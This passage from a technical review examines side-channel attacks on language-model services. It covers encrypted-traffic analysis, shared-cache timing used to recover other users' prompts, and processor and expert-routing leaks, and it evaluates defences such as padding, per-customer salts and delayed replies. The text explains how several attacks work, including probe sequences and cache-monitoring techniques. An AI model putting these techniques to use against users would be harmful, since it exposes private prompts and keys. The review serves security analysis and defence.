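The paper doesn't give the number of unrelated questions in the test set. Its description of the data split assigns all of them to training and validation, which can't be correct, because measuring precision requires some in the test set. The number can be estimated from the published results. Several models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, and several others 2.3% at 10% recall. Both values correspond to one false alarm in about 2,340 conversations. A fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions is 2,343, so the test set probably contained about that many.

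If a classifier wrongly flags none of $n$ independent unrelated questions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 2,343 questions, the limit is 0.128%. If an attacker monitored 10 million unrelated conversations and 1,000 about money laundering, 10% recall would mean correctly flagging 100 conversations. At that limit, the attacker would also wrongly flag about 12,800, so precision would be 0.8%. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, the limit would be 0.026% and precision could be as low as 4%.

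These are the worst cases consistent with the data, and the real precision may be far better. But the experiment can't distinguish a nearly perfect detector from one whose alarms are false more than 99% of the time. To show with the same confidence that at least half the alarms were real, at 10% recall, the classifier would have to process about 300,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm. *Whisper Leak* cautions that its projections extrapolate from the test set, but its abstract reports the 100% precision without that caveat.

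The attack could still do harm even though this one claim is weak. A police force that already suspects 50 people has far fewer innocent conversations to sort through than one that monitors a whole city. The police could also wait for several alarms from the same person. When the researchers collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, all three types of classifier also improved as the training set grew.

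### Models, tasks and agents

Earlier studies tested these attacks on different models and data, which made their results hard to compare. In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a common dataset of 60,000 interactions in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models. The prompts fall into six categories, including summarising, programming and mathematical reasoning. The researchers ran the models on their own server, so the recordings lack much of the variation of a commercial service.

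A classifier used packet sizes and timing to identify which of the ten models was answering, with 95.7% accuracy. With 20 candidates, its accuracy was 92.2%. It could also distinguish between two models built on the same base but trained differently afterwards. An attacker might use this to find out which model a service runs, for instance before choosing a jailbreak.

Identifying the category of a user's prompt was harder. For prompts it had never seen, the classifier identified the category from reply traffic alone 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Prompt length alone was enough to identify the category 51.7% of the time, because some categories had much longer prompts than others. An attack tested on traffic in both directions could therefore look better than it is. The abstract's rates, 97.7% for models and 76.7% for categories, are higher than those in the detailed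 results.

The dataset also covers *agents*, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of two to five agents work on ten types of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts, while an observer saw only their encrypted exchanges with the model. The paper gives 2,838 completed runs in its abstract and 3,970 usable ones in its methods section. A classifier identified the type of task in about 86% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78.0%, depending on how the team was organised. When the researchers trained the classifier on one form of organisation and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, so it had partly learned the team's structure rather than the task. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' server.

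Two attacks from 2025 target more personal information. As Pouryousef and colleagues describe them, NetEcho reconstructs prompts and replies by querying a service in advance and matching recorded traffic to text. AgentPrint identifies which agent application someone is using and what it is doing, then infers characteristics of the user from their activity over time. Months of traffic from a legal or medical assistant could reveal a good deal about a person even if the text stays hidden, though a single intercepted reply might reveal little.

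### Padding, batching and dummy packets

A provider can add filler to each message, send tokens in larger groups, insert fake packets or transmit at a fixed rate. The effects below were measured on different attacks, so the rows don't rank these defenses. An AUPRC also isn't directly comparable to the share of prompts an attacker identifies.

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Accuracy down by 70% (Wei and colleagues); AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9% (*Whisper Leak*) | Up to 8.7 times as much data per packet in the first test |
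| Padding to one fixed size | Accuracy down by 98% (Wei and colleagues) | 230 times as much data per packet |
| Batching | Accuracy down by up to 50% (Wei and colleagues); AUPRC from 98.2% to 94.8% with five tokens per batch (*Whisper Leak*) | Text appears in chunks |
| Dummy packets | AUPRC from 98.1% to 93.3% (*Whisper Leak*) | Two to three times as much traffic |
| Fixed sending rate | Removes differences in timing, by design (Carlini and Nasr) | At one token per 80 milliseconds, under 10% more data and a delay of 4 to 13 milliseconds per token |

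Random padding gives imperfect protection because the random amounts average out over many tokens. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 20 random characters to each of 400 tokens. The attacker can no longer read any single token's length, but the total padding will be close to 4,000 characters, typically within about 120. If the reply has 1,800 characters, subtracting 4,000 from the observed total gives a fair estimate of its length. Padding also leaves the number of packets and the pauses between them unchanged.

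Padding to a fixed size reduced nearly perfect identification to about the level of guessing, which neither random padding nor batching achieved in the same study. If the 230-fold increase in size applies to the text alone, a reply of 1,800 bytes grows to about 414 kilobytes, roughly the size of a photograph. This is modest for one user but may be prohibitive for a provider with hundreds of millions of users.

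Batching adds no extra data, and *Whisper Leak* found in simulations that sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. The researchers couldn't explain why GPT-4o mini, the model in the table, was an exception. A fixed sending rate hides only timing. Without padding, an observer could still use packet sizes to tell short tokens from long ones and real messages from empty ones.

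Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length leak. Providers began receiving notice of the *Whisper Leak* attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, and Mistral followed in September. In October, Microsoft added the same kind of random padding as OpenAI to models on its Azure cloud. By November 2025, some other providers had declined to act and several had not replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably for convenience rather than as a defence.

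Microsoft's padding is the only one of these fixes that *Whisper Leak* tested on live traffic, and it produced the fall from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers judged that the remaining leak probably posed no practical risk with current techniques, but their results give limited support for that. In their main survey, the same type of classifier had scored 91.3% on the same model without padding, so the unpadded scores from the two rounds of data collection differed by more than the padding's apparent effect. The comparison within the second round is fairer because the researchers recorded padded and unpadded traffic in parallel, but it still doesn't show how many false alarms an attacker would face when looking for a rare topic.

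### Untested conditions

*Whisper Leak* tested detection of one narrow topic: all 100 variants ask much the same thing and probably receive similar answers. A government might look for hundreds of topics at once. If it ran 100 detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their errors were independent, about 9.5% of conversations about none of the topics would trigger at least one. Nobody has measured how the errors would combine. It is also unknown whether a detector for a broad subject such as political dissent, where questions and answers vary far more, would come close to the reported accuracy.

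The background traffic was also artificial. Quora questions are short and stand alone, whereas real users paste in documents, ask for rewrites and return to a conversation hours later. Their phones may also be streaming music at the same time. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the attacker could tell exactly where each interaction began and ended. They also note that similar attacks on web browsing have performed worse on real traffic than in the laboratory.

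Long conversations could make the attack easier or harder. In Carlini and Nasr's simulations, accuracy rose with each exchange, but every conversation stayed on one topic, either medicine or programming. Real conversations may change topic, and *Whisper Leak* tested only single questions. Researchers have studied the defences even less. The 2026 dataset includes no padded or batched traffic, so it cannot show whether its more detailed analysis of packet patterns would defeat the protections providers introduced in 2025.

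## Learning other customers' prompts from shared caches

If a service keeps one cache for all its customers, one of them can test guesses about other people's prompts by timing their own requests. This attacker doesn't need to intercept replies on the network, so padding and batching, which hide the content of intercepted replies, don't address the attack. Stealing the cached vectors and tampering with them are separate attacks that need deeper access to the system.

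### What a fast response reveals

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time one cached token saves. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to process a token. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre processor, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so processing the token takes about 0.045 milliseconds. Loading its stored keys and values from memory instead takes about 0.00035 milliseconds.

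The time saved by caching one token is hard to detect over a network, but it adds up over a long prefix. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the time to first token on an A100 with a model of similar size. It was 149.6 milliseconds with an empty cache and 32.8 milliseconds with 2,119 tokens cached, a saving of about 0.055 milliseconds per cached token, which is close to the estimate.

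*Semantic caching* matches requests by meaning, while prefix caching requires identical opening text. The service computes an embedding of each request, looks for an earlier request with a similar embedding and, if it finds one, returns the old reply without running the model. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, requires a similarity of 0.8 by default, so two differently worded requests for a comedy film may get the same answer. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart by timing the reply. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words, but learns from a hit only that someone asked something similar.

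With either kind of cache, a fast response indicates that someone else has sent the same text. It doesn't identify the sender, but that may not matter if the text is specific enough. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uses a chatbot to process documents about a merger. A rival with a copy of one of those documents could submit it and learn that somebody is working on the deal.

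The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so repeating a guess gets a fast response whether or not the victim sent that text. To avoid this, the attacker sends unrelated requests that push older entries out. Song and colleagues needed 15 such requests to clear the cache of SGLang, an open-source serving engine, and 1,000 to clear GPTCache.

### The cost of guessing

Suppose another customer's prompt is 20 tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts, or about 10⁹⁴, far too many to try. But if the cache matches prompts one token at a time, the attacker can confirm the first token before guessing the second. Each position takes at most 50,000 guesses, so the whole prompt takes at most 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 guesses.

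Caching in blocks raises the cost again, because the attacker gets no signal until every token in a block is right. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a secret of $N$ tokens and blocks of $B$ tokens, the maximum number of guesses is

$$\frac{N}{B}\,V^{B}$$

when $B$ divides $N$.

| Tokens per block | Maximum guesses for a 20-token secret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 25 billion |
| 4 | About 3 × 10¹⁹ |
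| 20 | About 10⁹⁴ |

With vLLM's default block size of 16 tokens, the first block alone could contain any of about 10⁷⁵ token sequences. The last four tokens don't fill a block, so an attacker can't learn anything about them from the cache.

These figures assume that every token is equally likely, but real prompts are much more predictable. Song and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses a language model to guess likely continuations. Requiring matches of four tokens instead of one reduced the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49.0% and raised the number of requests per token from 215 to 471. That protection is useful, but much weaker than the factor of 30 trillion in the table implies.

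Prompts that follow a fixed template are even more exposed. Addagada considers a banking assistant whose prompts always ask it to show the transactions for a certain account in a certain month. The attacker knows every word except the account number and the month. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, whatever the block size, and fewer if the attacker knows which branch issued it. The attacker needs only one guess to check whether anyone has asked about a particular account in a particular month.

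### Attacks on laboratory systems

Song and colleagues tried to guess a chatbot's hidden system prompt token by token. They ran the chatbot themselves with SGLang, which can match prefixes to the exact token. The attacker first asks an ordinary question, which makes the server cache the system prompt, and then submits guesses at its opening words. The attacker compares the response time for each guess with that for a prompt ending in a rare token, which should miss the cache. With one measurement per guess, this test detected 88% of cache hits and wrongly flagged 10% of misses as hits. With ten measurements, the rates improved to 99% and 0.3%.

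The attack chose its guesses using a small language model trained on other system prompts. It averaged 5.57 guesses, or about 111 requests, per recovered token. The paper reports a recovery accuracy of 89%, but this is not the share of each prompt that was recovered. Among 200 target prompts, the 100 best recoveries averaged 11.6 tokens, and the longest was 81. The attack stopped after 80 guesses at any one position, so a single unusual word could end it.

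The same researchers tested semantic caching on a local chatbot that used GPTCache. The attacker tried to detect requests about a named person with a particular medical condition. A single probe detected 81.4% of such requests, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. The average false-positive rate with five probes was 5.6%, but that average includes requests on unrelated subjects. When the victim had asked about the right person but a different condition, the false-positive rate was 15.2%, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who already knows that the person is ill and wants to identify the condition.

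*PromptPeek*, published by Wu, Zhang and colleagues in 2025, uses the order in which replies arrive. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) explain that the attack depends on a scheduling rule available in SGLang, under which the server first handles the waiting request with the longest cached prefix. The attacker sends several candidate prompts among many dummy requests, and the server handles a correct guess ahead of the others. Addagada gives PromptPeek a success rate of 99% to 100% but describes the attack as a comparison of timing patterns, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

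*InputSnatch*, published by Zheng, Han and colleagues in 2024, targets the variable fields in forms and templates. According to Addagada, it recovered disease names in 62% of cases but symptom descriptions in only 13.5%, probably because symptoms can be worded in many more ways. Against semantic caches, it extracted 43% to 100% of the content, depending on the requests' area of law.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, compare attacks more directly by running three of them against three undefended models on SGLang. One was OptiLeak, which came after PromptPeek and also uses the order of replies. The table shows the share of targets that each attack recovered with up to 10,000 guesses.

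| Attack and target | DeepSeek 14B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird: one token out of 467 candidates | 92.4% | 33.4% | 6.2% |
| InputSnatch: a name and condition out of 250,000 pairs | 59.4% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| OptiLeak: one sensitive token | 68.8% | 81.8% | 67.6% |

The first two attacks work better on larger models, which take longer to process each token, so a cache hit saves more time. OptiLeak shows no such trend. Its attacker looks at whether a reply moves ahead in the queue, and so has less need to measure small time differences.

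### Tests on live services

Song and colleagues also built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial service. One test user uploaded documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, and another submitted documents from a known list to see which were already in the cache. Treating any response within two seconds as a cache hit gave an accuracy of 89% and a false-positive rate of 5%. All the requests went through one developer's account, so the experiment shows that users of the same application can spy on each other, but it doesn't show that separate DeepSeek customers can.

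In August 2024, the researchers tested 11 commercial services for caching by sending the same requests repeatedly. Seven responded faster to the repeats, including services from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers list these as cases of cache sharing, but they don't describe using a second account. Without one, a service that cached each customer's prompts separately would also have responded faster to the repeats. The researchers notified providers that September. By late December, the timing difference at OpenAI was no longer stable.

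*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how widely services share their caches. It compared the distributions of response times for prompts that should and shouldn't have been cached, with 250 samples per test. Song and colleagues report that the audit detected caching at eight of 17 providers, and they cite it as evidence that different organisations can share a cache. Detecting such sharing is much easier than reconstructing a stranger's prompt, because the auditor controls both accounts and knows what text to look for.

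### Separate caches and salts

The simplest defence is to stop customers from sharing a cache. In vLLM, the operator can do this with a *salt*, an extra value that the engine includes in the fingerprint of a prompt's first block. Because the fingerprints are chained, those of two customers with different salts never match, even if the customers send identical text. The attacker's timing tests therefore have no cache hits between customers to detect. KVGov, the defence Addagada proposed in August 2026, computes each salt from the customer's identity and a secret key on the server, which takes about 1.3 microseconds.

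The main drawback of isolating customers' caches is repeated computation. Yan and Zhang found that salts or separate caches raised the median time to first token on the 14-billion-parameter model by 44% to 46%. On Llama 3 8B, isolation reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many. Isolation causes less slowdown when customers' prompts have less text in common, and almost none when every prompt is unique.

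KVGov also includes a version that recomputes less because it adds the salt only where customers' prompts begin to differ. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens of shared instructions and 119 private ones, the engine can reuse the shared part for everyone and recompute eight blocks instead of 133. From the A100 measurements, Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, which preserves about 93% of the time saved by caching. Current engines have no setting for this version. It also protects only the text after the boundary, so an attacker could still find out which template somebody is using.

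In a simulation, KVGov reduced the success rate of three attacks from 100% to 0%. This is weak evidence of how it would perform in practice, because every cache hit in the simulation takes 5 milliseconds and every miss takes 50, and Addagada acknowledges that both percentages follow from how the simulation is built. The stronger argument for the defence is the cryptographic one, that different salts produce different fingerprints.

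Salts don't work for semantic caches, because attaching a salt doesn't change how similar two requests are in meaning. The operator has to search each customer's stored requests separately. Song and colleagues instead replaced names and other personal details with placeholders before the search. This added about 6 milliseconds to a cache hit that took 140, but it protects only the details the software detects.

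### Selective sharing and delayed replies

Some defences keep a shared cache and try to exclude sensitive text from it. SafeKV keeps new blocks private until a detector has cleared them. In Yan and Zhang's tests, it was as fast as an undefended system on public prompts and reduced the success rates of the three attacks to between 0% and 2.0%. The remaining successes came from sensitive text that the detector had wrongly cleared. Users whose text the detector flags as sensitive lose the benefit of sharing, so the slowdown depends on what they write.

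CachePrune also shares only text that it classifies as harmless. In its strictest form, it shares only fixed system prompts and retrieved documents. But the choice of document can reveal the question. For example, if an assistant fetches a public leaflet on HIV treatment, the cached copy can reveal that someone needed it.

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's own defence from November 2026, looks for attackers' behaviour. Reconstructing a secret takes many guesses that share the same opening text, so Mirage counts the different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. The first continuation gets a reply at normal speed. From the second onwards, Mirage delays the start of every reply until about 97% of genuine cache misses would have started. The GPU still uses the cache, so the delay adds no computing time. Mirage shifts the whole stream by the same amount, because holding back only the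 first token would make the next few arrive in a burst that reveals the cache hit. It also releases suspicious replies in random order, which defeats attacks like PromptPeek.

In the tests, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. The median response time for public prompts rose by less than 1.5%, while a user under suspicion waited 418 milliseconds instead of about 150. A version for semantic caches reduced detection of a target topic from 99.2% to around 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

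Mirage's mathematical guarantee applies only after the delays begin, and it depends on how closely delayed hits resemble misses. Yan and Zhang estimated the remaining difference by training a classifier on repeated measurements. It gave the attacker an advantage of about 6 points on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect detection. A better classifier might find a larger difference.

The first, undelayed guess is a more serious weakness. One guess reveals little about a long secret, but it is enough to check whether someone has uploaded a particular contract. Mirage also counts each logged-in user separately, so someone with 50 accounts would seem to get 50 undelayed guesses, enough to test a short list of diagnoses. The operator can set the number of undelayed guesses to zero, but then every legitimate user of a sensitive prefix waits about 417 milliseconds.

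### Where the saved time goes

Delaying the reply to a correct guess hides one effect of a cache hit, but Sun and Xiao, also writing in November 2026, show that the saved time remains visible in the timing of other requests. A serving engine processes requests in steps, each with a limit on the number of tokens, and starts the next step as soon as the last one ends. When the engine skips the work for a request's cached prefix, all the requests waiting behind that one start sooner.

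The attacker can therefore send a guess followed by a group of short requests and time only the short ones, which Sun and Xiao call *listeners*. The listeners contain random text unrelated to the secret. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 listeners finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Even a hit of 16 tokens can have a large effect if the attacker chooses request lengths that exactly fill the engine's steps. The small saving then moves most of the listeners into an earlier step, so they finish about 160 milliseconds sooner.

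Sun and Xiao measure success by *advantage*, the share of cached texts that the attacker identifies minus the share of uncached texts mistaken for cached ones. Perfect detection gives 1 and random guessing gives 0. They tested the attack while replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud at up to half the server's capacity. For secrets of at least 256 tokens, the listeners gave an advantage of at least 0.98. Timing the response to the guess itself gave at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token secret when other customers' requests were in the queue. Each test took 20 to 176 requests, with fewer required for longer secrets.

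As in the search for rare topics in encrypted traffic, false positives can outnumber true ones when the target is rare. The false-positive rate was below 0.61%, with 95% confidence. If one candidate text in 1,000 is really in the cache, a positive result could be right as little as 14% of the time. Sun and Xiao didn't test a commercial service, and under load their attack confirms whole texts but doesn't reconstruct unknown ones. The attack also weakens when a service spreads requests over several machines. With four machines, the advantage for a 1,024-token secret fell to between 0.60 and 0.71 when the service sent matching prompts to the same machine. When the service ignored the cache and assigned requests in rotation, a single guess gave an advantage of at most 0.11.

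The listeners defeat several proposed defences. Random delays with an average spread of 20 milliseconds, as in KVGov's simulation, left an advantage of almost 0.99 for secrets of 1,024 tokens or more. Reducing that advantage to 0.1 required delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. CacheSolidarity, which marks shared blocks and limits their later reuse, introduced a new leak because the attacker could detect the marks with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Selective sharing leaves the shared text exposed. In 85% to 97% of cases in a test of an assistant that looks up Wikipedia passages, the attacker identified which of four passages a victim's question had retrieved, but had to know when the victim asked.

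Sun and Xiao's argument appears to apply to Mirage, though they didn't test it. Mirage delays the reply to a suspicious guess while the GPU keeps using the cache at full speed, so requests behind the guess would still move forward. The listeners would reveal this unless Mirage delayed them as well.

The paper also proves a general limit. A customer benefits from text that others have cached only if something the customer can observe improves, such as the waiting time or the bill. An attacker with an ordinary account can observe the same improvement and use it as a signal. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage that the service allows in one test, $k$ is the number of other accounts that have sent or stored the text, and $R$ is the range over which the benefit can vary, then

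$$\text{average benefit}\leq R\,k\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose waiting times range from 0 to 2 seconds and three other accounts have sent the text. If the service allows an advantage of at most 0.01, sharing can save a customer at most 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06 seconds on average. If it allows no leakage, sharing saves no time. With 100 other accounts and the same 0.01 advantage, the limit rises to 2 seconds, which is the entire range and so restricts nothing. The result therefore limits the savings most for text that only a few customers have in common, which is also the text most likely to be private.

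A provider can still save computing power without any leakage. Sun and Xiao describe a design that simulates how long each request would take if customers didn't share a cache, skips the cached work and releases each reply at the simulated time. This frees GPU time for the provider, and customers see no difference. The simulation can't predict processing times exactly, so the provider must add a small pause to every step that might contain a cache hit. Under continuous heavy load, these pauses could use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

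### What providers document

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. According to the documentation they consulted in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, already provide some of this separation by limiting their caches to an organisation, workspace or account. Fireworks gives timing attacks as the reason. If the providers do what they document, an attacker can't use cache hits to test guesses about an unrelated customer's prompts.

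Users who share an account remain exposed, as they were in the DeepSeek experiment, and they may not know that they share one. Many people reach commercial models through resellers, and Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found resellers that merge their clients' identities. The provider then sees a single customer and can tell the clients apart only if the reseller passes on an identifier for each.

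## Leakage from the processors that run a model

A language model running on the user's own computer sends no packets over a network and shares no KV cache with other customers, but it still shares a processor with the machine's other programs. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a program without special privileges can recover text from a model running on the same machine. In a data centre, that program may belong to another tenant, and the cloud operator controls the whole machine.

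### How one program detects another's memory accesses

A spying program can time its own use of a processor cache it shares with another program, even though it can't read that program's memory. The cache stores data in lines, usually of 64 bytes, and attackers probe it in two main ways.

The *Flush+Reload* technique works when two programs use the same physical copy of some data, which is common because the operating system often keeps a single copy of a file that several programs have open. The attacker removes a line from the cache, waits briefly and reads it again. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) measured such reads at about 100 processor cycles if the data was in the cache and about 370 if it wasn't. A fast read therefore means the other program has probably used that line in the meantime.

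*Prime+Probe* needs no shared data. A cache is divided into sets that each hold a few lines, and the address of a piece of data determines its set. The attacker fills a set with their own data, waits, then times reading the data back. A slow read means that something else has pushed out part of the attacker's data. This reveals much less detail than an attack using shared data, since a huge number of addresses map to each set.

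Both techniques reveal where a program looked in memory, but not what it found there. They expose text only if the location depends on the text, as it does in two steps of running a language model. The model looks up each input token's row in its embedding table, and the software later looks up each output token's number in another table to find the characters to display. The embedding lookup exposes replies as well as prompts, because each generated token becomes input before the model produces the next.

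### Watching the embedding table

Adiletta and Sunar attacked llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Their spying program opened the same model file, so the two programs shared memory. The file's header gives the position of the embedding table, and multiplying a token's number by the size of a row gives the position of that token's row in the table. The spying program then cycled through a list of rows, checking each one.

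If that list is too short, the spy misses most of the vocabulary, but if it is too long, the evidence disappears from the cache before the spy gets back to it. About 200 tokens worked best, out of a vocabulary of 128,000. On an Intel server processor with an Nvidia 2070 Super graphics card, the spy detected up to 40% of the tokens in English replies. However, that figure overstates how much of the meaning leaks, because the spy was watching for the most frequent tokens, which are mainly articles, conjunctions and prepositions. In a reply about a biopsy, for example, it would be much more likely to catch "the" than "malignant".

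The attack works better on API keys, the secret codes that give programs access to online services. Users sometimes paste these keys into requests for code. A key made of random digits and letters from a to f is built from a relatively small set of tokens. By monitoring 200 of these tokens, Adiletta and Sunar recovered 80% of a key from one exchange with the model, but they needed 18 exchanges to recover the whole key. Monitoring 400 tokens reduced that to nine. For an attacker to recover the whole key this way, the victim would have to keep using it in the conversation.

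*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) monitored the model's entire vocabulary. On recent Intel processors, the first attempt produced about 5.6 million false signals per second. The attacking program kept a list of memory addresses to check, and the processor, which tries to load data before a program requests it, caused the false signals by fetching the data at every address on the list. Gao and colleagues subtracted a fixed number from each address before storing it, so the entries no longer looked like addresses and the processor stopped fetching them.

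The researchers used timing to correct the remaining errors. A model generates tokens at a steady rate, about 100 per second in one test, so a signal that arrives between the expected times is probably false, and a gap where a signal was due suggests a missing token. They trained a language model on simulated data to make these corrections. Prompts were harder to recover because the model processes their tokens together and the attacker sees them in a jumbled order. A second language model rearranged them, using the recovered reply as a guide.

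The attack worked on five models with roughly 3 to 10 billion parameters, running on an Intel 13900K processor and an Nvidia 3060 graphics card. On average, the recovered replies were 94.8% similar to the originals, character by character, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar. Similarity fell to about a third for prompts of around 200 tokens, because the number of possible token orders grows extremely fast with length.

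The reported 99.9% success rate for prompts rests on a lenient measure, which counts a recovery as successful if its similarity in meaning exceeds 0.77, a threshold based on a survey of 100 people. In a separate test, a language model that saw only the reply still succeeded 95.8% of the time, because an answer usually reveals the subject of the question. The leaked prompt tokens mostly improved the wording, raising character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%.

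Both attacks fail if the embedding table and its lookups are on a separate graphics card, because a spy on the main processor can't probe the card's own memory and caches this way. But using a graphics card doesn't guarantee protection. Gao and colleagues tested ten programs for running models, with default settings. All ten leaked when the model ran on the main processor. Nine still leaked with a graphics card, because local software usually leaves the embedding lookup on the main processor. Only Hugging Face's Transformers did the lookup on the card. Leaving the lookup on the main processor may also explain the leak in *Spill The Beans*, which Adiletta and Sunar tentatively attributed to an Nvidia feature that shares memory between the two processors.

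A program can block this route by loading a private copy of the model file. In llama.cpp, that made loading 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when several copies of the program were running. This protection is incomplete because some operating systems merge identical memory pages to save space, which makes them shared again.

### Turning tokens back into text

Even when the whole model runs on a graphics card, the main processor normally converts the output tokens into text. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) attacked this conversion in *Detokenization Leaks*. The conversion table is private to the victim's program, but the code that reads it is shared. Their spy program used Flush+Reload on the code to detect when a conversion was starting, then Prime+Probe to see which of the 64 sets in the processor's smallest cache the lookup touched.

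Suppose each table entry takes up 32 bytes. On a typical PC, token number $r$ then falls into set

$$c=\left\lfloor\frac{32r \bmod 4096}{64}\right\rfloor .$$

Tokens 1,000, 1,001 and 1,128 all fall into set 52. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 2,000 share each set. A classifier correctly identified tokens from single measurements less than 1% of the time.

The researchers therefore sorted tokens with similar cache traces into 64 groups and trained language models to translate a sequence of groups into English. Weiss's 2024 attack on encrypted traffic had used a similar method with token lengths.

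To learn the groups, the spy has to query the local model itself. About 250 requests to repeat chosen tokens were enough, and took six minutes. Using ordinary-looking requests instead took 7,650 of them over about three hours. The results apply only until the victim's program restarts. The spy must also run on the same physical core as the victim, using simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once.

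The table shows how often the attack recovered the first 32 tokens of a general chatbot reply, as judged by another language model.

| Test | Victim model | Judged equivalent in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 11th-generation Intel desktop | Phi-3-mini | 61.6% |
| 11th-generation Intel desktop | Llama 3 | 44.5% |
| 13th-generation Intel laptop processor | Phi-3-mini | 38.4% |
| 13th-generation Intel laptop processor | Llama 3 | 32.0% |
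| Live attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Phi-3-mini | 30.1% |

For the desktop results, the researchers matched existing texts with cache measurements of individual tokens. The OpenClaw test, in which the spy watched replies as the agent produced them, is the most realistic, and its success rate was half that of the comparable desktop test. Even 30.1% may be too high, because the judge counted some poor reconstructions as successes. In one example from the desktop and laptop tests, it accepted a reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi.

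Turning off simultaneous multithreading blocks the attack but can cut a processor's performance by 25% to 35%. Software could instead shuffle the table from time to time, forcing the spy to learn the groups again.

### Which experts a token visits

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token. A small router scores the experts for the token's hidden state $u$ and selects the highest-scoring set $I$. The layer's output is

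$$h=u+\sum_{i\in I}g_i\,e_i(u),$$

where $e_i(u)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. This saves most of the computation, but the selection depends on the text. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so a record of the choices across 26 layers can come close to identifying a token.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to observe these choices. The model processes one token at a time while writing a reply, so an attacker can try to see which experts each token uses. On an AMD processor, the attack used a Linux function to move the first memory page of every expert out to disk, let the model produce a token, and then timed the loading of each page. Pages that loaded quickly belonged to experts the model had just used. This method identified 99.2% of the active experts.

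Graphics cards have no such function, so on an Nvidia A6000 the spy targeted a cache of recent address translations. It cleared the cache by reading 4 gigabytes of irrelevant data, then checked which experts' addresses had returned to it after the next token. Neighbouring experts partly share entries, so if experts 60 and 62 are active, expert 61 appears active too. The spy identified active experts with 94.3% accuracy. From the recovered choices, the researchers reconstructed 92.8% of reply tokens on the AMD processor and 82.5% on the graphics card.

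Prompts leak less because the model processes their tokens together. The attacker learns only how many tokens each expert received, and infers this from the expert's running time on the main processor or from performance counters on the graphics card. Ding and colleagues used these counts to identify which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V2 Lite (64 experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
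|---|---|---|---|
| Known template, about 50 tokens | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Template absent from the attacker's training data | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Free text, about 50 tokens | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free text, about 150 tokens | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

The paper's headline rate of 99.8% is for known templates, where only the patient's details vary. For this table, the researchers read the expert counts directly from the model's software. They repeated only one test, the short-template test on DeepSeek, with counts measured through the hardware. The free-text results therefore show how much information the routing contains, but not how much an attacker would recover.

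The same applies to their experiments on images. They identified the person in a photograph from 300 candidates 25.0% of the time, using expert counts from DeepSeek-VL2, which accepts pictures and text. They also inferred 40 yes-or-no features of each face with an average accuracy of 85.3%. Baldness and hats were among the easiest to infer, but both are uncommon in celebrity photographs, so a program that always answered "no" would also do well on them.

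*Dense* models send every token through the same weights and don't have this leak. The mixture-of-experts design is widespread, however, and Ding and colleagues list Gemini 1.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models that use it.

### What confidential computing leaves exposed

A cloud operator already controls the machine, so it doesn't have to plant a spying program. Confidential computing is meant to keep the operator out by running the customer's software in a trusted execution environment. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), encrypts the memory of the customer's whole virtual machine.

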